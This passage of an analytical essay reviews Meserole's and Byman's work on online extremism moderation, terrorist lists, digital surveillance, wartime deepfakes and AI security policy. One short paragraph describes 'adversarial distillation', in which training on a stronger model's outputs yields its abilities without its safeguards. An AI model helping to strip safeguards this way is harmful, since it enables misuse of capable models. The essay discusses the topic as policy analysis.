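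Byman and Meserole also wanted companies to hire more moderators, with better pay, higher status and more knowledge of languages and regions. Facebook's software and internal teams already found most jihadist material on the platform. In the first nine months of 2018, the company acted on 14.3 million pieces of content related to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and only 41,000, or 0.3%, came from outside reports. Skilled moderators matter more for judging context. One moderator told The Intercept that users could get banned for sharing a picture of the comic Hitler in the film *Jojo Rabbit*.

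To help smaller companies, the essay called for more information sharing and asked Facebook and others to publish the full list of whom they ban, with brief reasons. It also asked large companies to report how many complaints they receive, how quickly they respond and how much legitimate content they remove by mistake. A company could reduce mistaken removals by removing only the most obvious cases, so it would also need to estimate how much terrorist content it misses.

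Finally, Byman and Meserole wanted other platforms to copy two of Facebook's restrictions. Facebook had begun barring people from live-streaming after a single offence, such as sharing a terrorist group's statement without comment, and it had limited message forwarding on WhatsApp in India. The live-streaming rule can't stop an attacker who has no earlier offence. Brookings' *How big tech and policymakers miss the mark when fighting online extremism*, a commentary from the same month, describes another way around such rules. Three neo-Nazi podcasters streamed on YouTube to use its audience chat and bandwidth, deleted each video before it could get them banned, and reposted it on BitChute, a site with looser rules.

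### Whether removal works

Byman and Meserole wrote that "such crackdowns work", citing the reduced jihadist presence on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. This is evidence that companies can clear jihadists from their own platforms, but it doesn't show that those removed give up.

Tamar Mitts of Columbia University followed more than 100 hate groups and militant organisations across platforms. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) reports Mitts's finding that extremist content often spread elsewhere after one platform banned a group. People who moved to Gab after Twitter suspended them were significantly more likely to post hateful content and to engage with posts from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. These people chose to move to Gab, so the result doesn't cover those who stopped posting.

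Fishman's account of what terrorists need from the internet helps explain the mixed results. Terrorists need a platform the public already uses to find new supporters, but they can keep existing supporters together on a small app because committed people will follow them there. Removal from a large platform therefore probably makes recruitment harder but may leave the committed members in a more extreme setting. Small platforms can also act against extremists. In late 2022, the messaging app TamTam removed more than a dozen channels linked to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network, after users began to arrive from Telegram.

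### Objections to shared and private blocking

Extremists move between platforms, so companies have a reason to work together to block them. Douek (2020) argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that the way companies cooperate makes the problem of unaccountable power worse. Outsiders could not see what was in GIFCT's hash database or who had added it, and no independent body could audit it. If one company wrongly labelled a news clip as terrorist content, others were likely to remove it too, and the person who posted it would struggle to find out which company had made the mistake.

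Platforms and governments often mistake legitimate material for terrorist content. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses. In 2019 a French government unit reported more than 500 Internet Archive URLs as terrorist propaganda, including a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. In slides from April 2021, Douek noted that 72% of GIFCT's database fell under "glorification", a category without a clear definition. Douek also warned that joint action by platforms looks more legitimate than it is. After Christchurch, GIFCT's members announced more than 800 new hashes, but nobody outside the group could check whether any came from legitimate news reports.

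Sharing can also protect speech, as Douek acknowledges. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a site that Islamic State supporters used heavily. One option was to remove everything in Arabic, but after joining GIFCT he could target terrorist propaganda more precisely. Douek therefore wants outside oversight and a way to correct mistakes, which seems better than leaving each small site to cope alone. Publishing the names of banned groups, as Byman and Meserole proposed, would help only partly, because it would not reveal which files companies block.

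Alexander Guittard, a former US counterterrorism official, objected to private companies deciding who is a terrorist and what to remove. He argued in *Counterterrorism Is a Public Function* (2019) that legislatures should define terrorism and set the limits of speech. Banks complained about the cost and their customers' rights when the US first required them to report suspicious transactions in 1970, but the Supreme Court upheld the law. Airlines also resisted passenger screening until hijackers nearly crashed a plane into a nuclear reactor in 1972.

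The comparison works less well for speech. Banks report possible crimes, whereas much of what terrorists do online is legal in the US, as Guittard concedes. Fishman argued that companies' voluntary work achieves far more than regulation is likely to. He had an obvious interest in that view. Facebook's millions of removals suggest he was right about the volume, though they don't show who should decide what to remove.

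### What happened to the proposals

GIFCT adopted the RUSI paper's caution about terrorist lists. In guidance that cites the paper, it advises companies to prefer lists with transparent procedures, compare several lists and consider each government's human rights record. Each company still has to decide how to combine the lists. Banning only the groups listed by all five countries in Meserole and Byman's comparison would have covered at most 11 groups. A company that banned any group listed by even one of those countries would have accepted the political choices behind every government's list.

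Tech Against Terrorism also cited the paper but wanted democratic governments, rather than companies, to decide who is a terrorist. Its 2023 report proposed that countries designate lone attackers automatically, which would make their manifestos and videos illegal by default. It also recommended public offices like New Zealand's Classification Office, which bans specific material and hears appeals. These ideas handle lone attackers better than a list of groups can, though a public office would struggle to keep up with the volume of content.

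Governments later listed more far-right groups. Sterman and colleagues, whose work was supported by Facebook's parent company, Meta, counted 12 white supremacist groups designated by the five countries that Meserole and Byman had compared. Canada had listed the Proud Boys, but the US had designated only the Russian Imperial Movement and had left it off its main list of foreign terrorist organisations.

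Facebook refused to publish its own list, even after its Oversight Board recommended publication several times. The company said that disclosure would endanger staff and help banned groups evade the rules. In October 2021 The Intercept published a leaked copy with more than 4,000 names. It showed the uncritical borrowing that Meserole and Byman had warned about. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries, including the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company, came from a US sanctions list called Specially Designated Global Terrorists.

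The leak also showed that Facebook sorted groups into three tiers, somewhat like Byman's three lists. Users could not praise the terrorist, hate and criminal groups in the top tier at all, but they could praise the nonviolent acts of rebels in the second tier, who mainly fought governments. They could freely discuss groups in the third tier, which included many American militias. Critics told The Intercept that the harshest rules fell mainly on Muslim regions and communities. Facebook replied that it sorted groups by their behaviour and that the top tier included hundreds of hate groups.

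Facebook placed the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, only in the middle tier, yet some Oromo users said they could not even mention its name, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's 'Dangerous Individuals and Organizations' list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021). Just Security's *So What Does Facebook Take Down?* argues that Facebook should admit that it decides for itself whom to ban.

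Cooperation on live-streamed attacks has improved, and Stabile considers GIFCT's system for responding to them much better than what existed in the late 2010s. But several of GIFCT's founding companies have since cut their safety staff, the opposite of what Byman and Meserole had asked for, and X reportedly left GIFCT's board in late 2024. If large companies contribute fewer hashes to GIFCT's database, the small companies that depend on it will catch less terrorist content.

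### US designations since 2025

In February 2025 the US designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and Canada later designated many of the same groups. Under the RUSI criteria, a cartel that kills for profit is a criminal group, not a terrorist one, so a company that copies these lists now uses a broader definition of terrorism than Meserole and Byman advised. Stabile also reported that senior US officials had signalled less interest in white supremacist violence and had threatened to use counterterrorism powers against civil rights activists and supporters of antifa, a loose far-left movement.

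On 26 August 2026 the US imposed terrorism sanctions on Autistici/Inventati, a technology collective based in Italy. D'Abrosca (2026) reported in *State Dept reveals Portland Antifa connection to Hamas, Iran's IRGC* that the State Department accused the collective of providing encrypted tools to antifa cells, Hamas and Hezbollah. Within days, websites that relied on the collective began to go offline, according to Phillips and D'Abrosca (2026) in *Antifa-linked sites go dark after State Department terror designation of tech collective*. The State Department said activists had used one of them, a Portland site, to publish immigration officers' personal details and organise violence against federal agents.

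Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools meant for groups like the Islamic State against its domestic opponents. The collective is now on the US sanctions list from which Facebook had copied nearly 1,000 names by 2021. Any platform that still copies the list without checking it would treat the collective, a provider of online services, as a terrorist group, whether or not the collective had itself used or threatened violence.

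## What technology gives to terrorists and to states

### Simple attacks by a sophisticated group

Meserole was already worried in 2017 about encrypted tools, which the State Department accused Autistici/Inventati of providing. Yet in his essay for Brookings that year, he noted that many of the Islamic State's attacks were becoming simpler, even as the group used phones to recruit and to direct attacks remotely. Cells in Australia and Spain had found that complex plots may do more damage but are also more likely to go wrong or attract the police. A van attack requires far less training and, as the attack in Nice showed, can be as destructive as a bomb.

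A terrorist group that can obtain an advanced weapon won't necessarily use it, because an attack with a van may be more reliable and easier to keep secret, even if it is less destructive. Meserole's account of encryption suggests when groups might adopt a new technology. Ordinary Islamic State supporters benefited from encryption only once apps managed the keys for them. If AI follows the same pattern, terrorists will adopt it when it becomes easy to use and dependable, which may be well after it becomes powerful.

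Terrorists' skill still mattered in 2017. Up to 40,000 foreigners had travelled to fight in Syria, and many were going home. Meserole cited research by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, which found that domestic attacks were far more lethal when they involved veterans of earlier campaigns.

### Insurgency as a contest for information

Meserole's 2018 review, "Wars of None", takes its premise from *Small Wars, Big Data*, a book by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro. Insurgents can hide among civilians, so government forces cannot defeat them unless local people reveal who and where they are. The government tries to get civilians to talk and the insurgents try to keep them quiet, using methods that can range from building a school to massacring a village.

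Insurgents can use mobile phones to coordinate, and civilians can use them to inform the government about insurgents. Berman, Felter and Shapiro compared the spread of phone networks in Iraq with the level of insurgent violence and found that phones appeared to reduce it. They attributed this to civilians being able to report insurgents easily and anonymously. The Taliban and Boko Haram repeatedly attacked phone towers, even though they could have used the networks themselves, which suggests that they thought phones helped the government more.

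Meserole combined this theory with *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, to describe two possible futures. In one, AI becomes cheap and widely available, and insurgents may be able to build autonomous weapons nearly as good as a government's. The Islamic State had already used commercial drones in Iraq and Syria, and Meserole imagined similar drones with object-recognition software.

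If AI instead favours scale and central control, a government supplied by the US or China could track everyone through cameras and sensors and would no longer need informants. Meserole called this the "big brother" approach, as opposed to winning civilians' "hearts and minds" or using "brute force" against them. He thought such a large advantage in information might even limit the need for violence, hence his title.

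He expected AI to strengthen insurgents in weak or failing states and leave them less room to operate everywhere else.

The Iraqi evidence supports only part of this argument. Phones seem to have reduced violence because some civilians chose to inform, and a system that bypasses civilians loses the information they would have volunteered. The conclusion is also hard to disprove. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 fits it, but almost any government looks weak after it has lost. A fair test would have to measure each state's strength before the war.

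### Surveillance in Xinjiang and abroad

Meserole's later work on China describes the most developed version of the "big brother" approach. In *Exporting digital authoritarianism* (2019), he and Alina Polyakova, a Russia specialist, compare the Chinese and Russian methods. They define digital authoritarianism as authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to surveil, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad.

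In Xinjiang, western China, the government responded to riots in 2009 and several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014 with mass arrests and new technology. Police at checkpoints scanned Uighurs' eyes and often collected their DNA. The authorities put satellite navigation in every vehicle and forced some people to install spyware on their phones. Polyakova and Meserole reported that the government was holding up to a million people in camps and other facilities.

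In *USCIRF Virtual Hearing on Technological Surveillance of Religion in China*, Meserole (2020) told a US government commission on religious freedom how a central platform helped officials analyse the data. He gave an estimate that 10% of Uighur Muslims had passed through the camps.

In Xinjiang, a strong state closed the space for insurgency, as Meserole had predicted, but better information did not reduce coercion. Meserole thought the software for recognising religious minorities was probably inaccurate, yet police were using it in real time. Xinjiang's rules on extremism were so vague that officials could search the data for grounds for detaining someone. Such surveillance may be more useful for finding pretexts than insurgents. Because China combined it with mass detention, any fall in violence can't be credited to surveillance alone. Meserole had criticised *Small Wars, Big Data* for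 neglecting brute force, and the same omission weakens his own "wars of none" scenario.

Polyakova and Meserole worried most that China would sell these systems abroad. They counted at least 18 countries using Chinese surveillance technology and 36 governments that had held Chinese-led training on managing information or new media. In Ethiopia, the security services used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor journalists and opposition activists. In Ecuador, 4,300 government cameras sent footage to the intelligence services.

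These sales complicate the 2018 prediction, since a weak state can buy a system that it couldn't build. Russia offers a cheaper model that relies more on restrictive laws and intimidation. Russian internet providers must install equipment that copies traffic for the security service. But such control can work badly. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, the regulator blocked at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupted banks and transport, but failed to stop the app.

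The count of 18 countries shows how far the technology had spread, but not whether it helped governments defeat anyone. Later figures have a similar limit. For example, *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism*, testimony published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that more than half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras are in China.

Polyakova and Meserole wanted the US to designate governments as "digital authoritarian" if they routinely used mass surveillance without safeguards, and to impose heavy sanctions on their suppliers. The month before, Meserole and Byman had argued that diplomacy influenced who was put on terrorist lists, and it could influence these designations too. Polyakova and Meserole's examples of customers for Chinese technology include Singapore and Dubai, and the US would have diplomatic reasons not to designate either.

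### Attackers' use of AI by 2026

The best recent evidence in Meserole's own work concerns hacking. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a congressional subcommittee in June, reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents throughout their operations, from reconnaissance to stealing data. It also reports that low-skilled criminals were making money from AI, in part by selling ransomware it had written. Meserole thought small water, energy and healthcare operators were especially exposed, because automation could make it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers had once ignored.

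Both futures from 2018 are visible here. States and unskilled attackers have both gained new capabilities, and the weakest defenders face the greatest danger. As with the encrypted apps, the low-skilled criminals benefited once the technology did the difficult part for them. But none of this is evidence about insurgency. The attackers Meserole described worked for governments or for profit, and ransomware gangs, unlike insurgents, don't depend on villagers keeping quiet. He also noted that nobody yet knew which kinds of attacker would gain most from AI.

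Meserole was particularly concerned about "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model can acquire the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards. If the company then releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it. In 2018 he had expected open-source software to bring advanced AI to insurgents, and distillation is a more specific way this could happen.

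### Deepfakes in war

In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video on a Ukrainian news site appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. His office, which had warned of such a fake before the war, immediately disowned the video. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) called this the first high-profile use of a deepfake in an armed conflict and expected nearly every state and armed group to become able to make deepfakes.

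The paper explains deepfake video through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two programs. A generator produces fake images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator uses the result to make a better fake, and the process repeats until neither program improves.

Researchers at Northwestern University used this method and freely available software to build a demonstration system called TREAD, which learns to transfer one person's speech and expressions to another person's face and voice. In their example, the dead Islamic State leader Abu Mohammad al-Adnani appears to repeat a speech by Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. Byman and colleagues estimated that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could build something similar on equipment that "may cost no more than $10,000". That figure doesn't include the work of building the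 system or convincing an audience that the result is real.

The paper describes many possible uses of deepfakes in war. A government could fake an enemy's invasion plan as a pretext for attacking first. It could also issue false orders to enemy troops, or fake footage of their commanders mocking the dead. Insurgents might fake an atrocity to turn civilians against an army, and a rival power might divide allies with a fake video of one leader insulting another.

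Deepfakes can also do damage even when they fool nobody. Soldiers who have learned to distrust videos may ignore a real order. Politicians can dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". In Gabon, a stiff televised address by the president led critics to question his fitness to rule, and soldiers attempted a coup. The video may have been a deepfake, or the president may have been ill.

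Much of this was necessarily speculation, because the paper was about a new weapon. Its historical cases, such as German officers posing as Poles in 1939 to justify an invasion, show that deception in war long predates AI, but not how much more a deepfake would achieve. The one clear wartime example of a deepfake failed, and Byman and colleagues acknowledged that deepfakes often would.

Byman and colleagues doubted that detection software would work in the long term. Detectors can look for oddities around the edge of a face or a mismatch between mouth and sound, but a forger can use the newest detector as the discriminator and train the generator to fool it. They thought detection might eventually become impossible or too slow. They recommended ways to prove that messages are genuine, such as confirming an order with a code sent separately.

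### The Deepfakes Equities Process

Byman and colleagues also asked when democracies should use deepfakes. They opposed deepfake propaganda, even in reply to an enemy's, because democracies depend more on public trust. But they expected officials to find some secret operations tempting, and wanted a formal procedure, the Deepfakes Equities Process, to weigh the benefits and risks first.

*The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) models its proposal on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses when an agency discovers an unknown software flaw. The government can keep the flaw secret and exploit it, or tell the manufacturer so that everyone is safer. According to the paper, ten agencies try to agree and take a majority vote if they can't. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

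They wanted the Justice Department to check whether a proposed deepfake was legal and other officials to consider its effect on Americans. The Commerce Department could raise concerns about relations with social media companies. If the military proposed a fake video of Vladimir Putin boasting that he had deceived Russians about Ukraine, for example, another agency might object that it would discredit genuine footage of Russian atrocities that came out later.

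The analogy between software flaws and deepfakes is weaker than it looks. When an agency reports a software flaw, the manufacturer can fix it, which is a clear benefit to weigh against exploiting the flaw. Declining to make a deepfake protects trust, but no agency can easily measure how much. The existing process for software flaws is also secretive, and most of what the public knows about it comes from a document released in 2017. If deepfakes were handled the same way, citizens would have to trust a secret decision about whether to deceive people.

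Byman and colleagues answered the objection that democracies should not use deepfakes at all by arguing that governments will consider them anyway, so it is better to have rules. They pointed to the search for Osama bin Laden, in which the US reportedly exploited a local polio vaccination programme and damaged trust in later health campaigns. The case shows that a democracy may take such a risk, but also that officials accepted lasting public harm to pursue one important target. A committee drawn mainly from security agencies might well do the same.

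Their best case for an exception is a fake that prevents a massacre, such as a video of extremist leaders telling followers not to use violence. They also suggested absurd deepfakes that teach the public how easy forgery is, but a ban on deceptive deepfakes would still allow these because they don't deceive anyone.

Byman wrote a sequel, *Government Use of Deepfakes*, with Linna and Subrahmanian but without Meserole. They generally advise governments against using deepfakes but allow for rare exceptions. They list seven factors for officials to consider: the deepfake's likely effectiveness, audience, potential harms, legality, target and goal, and whether anyone could trace it back to the government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published the paper on 12 March 2024, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Questions to Ask About Government Use of Deepfakes* (2024).

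In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian added that the White House should run the review and that a civil society representative with security clearance should probably take part. The representative would have less stake in the operation, but the public still couldn't check the decision. They also warned that a deepfake might provoke an enemy to invade sooner or purge its officers.

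Some of the technical claims were soon out of date. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, have largely replaced GANs for making realistic images and video, though the 2023 paper did mention them. The paper also described a forger with machine-learning training and a $10,000 computing cluster. Only months later, by May 2023, the same authors were writing that anyone could make deepfakes with consumer apps and no programming training.

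Their view of detection changed too. In 2023 Byman and Subrahmanian, with their co-authors, expected detectors to fall behind deepfakes. A year later, with Linna, they wrote that detection was improving "by leaps and bounds" and that the public would usually learn that a deepfake was fake. The two views are compatible if the first is about new videos and the second about old ones. A forger can train the next fake to beat today's detector but can't alter a video that others have already saved, so a government's deepfake has to fool every detector built afterwards. This makes the case against governments using deepfakes stronger than it was in the original paper. If exposure is likely, officials need a benefit large enough to justify the loss of trust as well as the deception.

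### The security agenda of the Brookings AI initiative

Meserole was writing about AI and rivalry between great powers before he became deputy director of the Brookings AI initiative in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) begins with an old problem in international relations, in which a country unsure of a rival's plans builds up its forces for safety, the rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less secure. Meserole argued that AI makes this worse because neither the US nor China knows how the other will use it in battle or how powerful the technology will become.

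Meserole considered full cooperation unrealistic and completely separating the two economies too expensive. His "least worst option" was to trade AI applications fairly freely, restrict exports of the hardware needed to produce them, and set up channels for sharing information. Byman edited the essay and introduced it.

Export controls recur in Meserole's later work. Polyakova and Meserole recommended in 2019 that the US and Europe consider wider controls on advanced processors and sensors. In his 2020 testimony, Meserole urged the US to work with the Netherlands and Japan to block sales of the machines that print advanced chips. The three countries later restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but this doesn't show that his advice influenced them. The subject was already prominent in Washington. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New Big Brother* (2020), a minority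 staff report on China and digital authoritarianism, is dated the day before he testified.

Terrorism was a smaller part of this agenda. Meserole told the commission that democracies must uphold their own standards for AI in counterterrorism, but most of his recommendations concerned China. CNAS's *Dr. Chris Meserole*, a biography from his time as deputy director, says he researches AI and security, particularly how to stop the spread of digital authoritarianism. In May 2020 he moderated a panel on technology infrastructure at *Global China*, a Brookings event on China's technological reach.

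The initiative's aims were broader. AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020) reproduces a statement listing the initiative's ideals, which include economic and national security, transparency, fairness and inclusion. These could include Meserole's interests, but an AI programme in Washington would probably have mentioned national security without him. The deepfakes paper carried the name of Brookings' Foreign Policy program, and the paper with Polyakova appeared in the "Democracy & Disorder" series.

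Meserole worked on extremism, wrote about AI and security, and helped run the initiative, but the documents don't show that the terrorism research set its agenda. They show a clearer link from his essay on the security dilemma to China, surveillance and the unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, he organised.

### After Brookings

Meserole was still executive director of the Frontier Model Forum when he testified in June 2026. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like GIFCT, it brings competing companies together to share information about threats, but it focuses on different ones. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* covers AI capabilities that could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, as well as models' ability to act autonomously.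 The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its *Publications* shows steady work since then on biological misuse, cyber risks, nuclear security and AI agents.

Meserole told Congress that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted ways to learn what advanced AI could do. The Forum publishes some of its findings but also keeps a private channel. Douek objected that outsiders could not check what companies shared through GIFCT, and the same objection could apply here. But the case for secrecy is stronger than at GIFCT, because publishing details of an unfixed vulnerability could help attackers, and sharing a warning doesn't remove anyone's speech.

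In his testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also argued that the latest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast a score of 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models began 2026 at around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. A software engineering test is only an indirect guide to hacking ability, but Meserole also cited nearly two years in which AI systems had become better at finding real software flaws.

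The Brookings initiative has moved towards measurement and standards. Brookings (2025) announced Elham Tabassi as the initiative's new director on 30 January. Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and still directs the initiative, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*. Tabassi is a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development, while Meserole was in the Foreign Policy program.

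The current statement of aims, Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology*, focuses largely on the lack of standard methods for testing and monitoring AI. It lists the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology as a participating centre but does not mention terrorism or extremism. The initiative still covers relations with China, and in July 2026 its geopolitics page, *AI’s Impact on International and Geopolitical Dynamics*, featured a piece from Geneva about AI, security and US-China dialogue.
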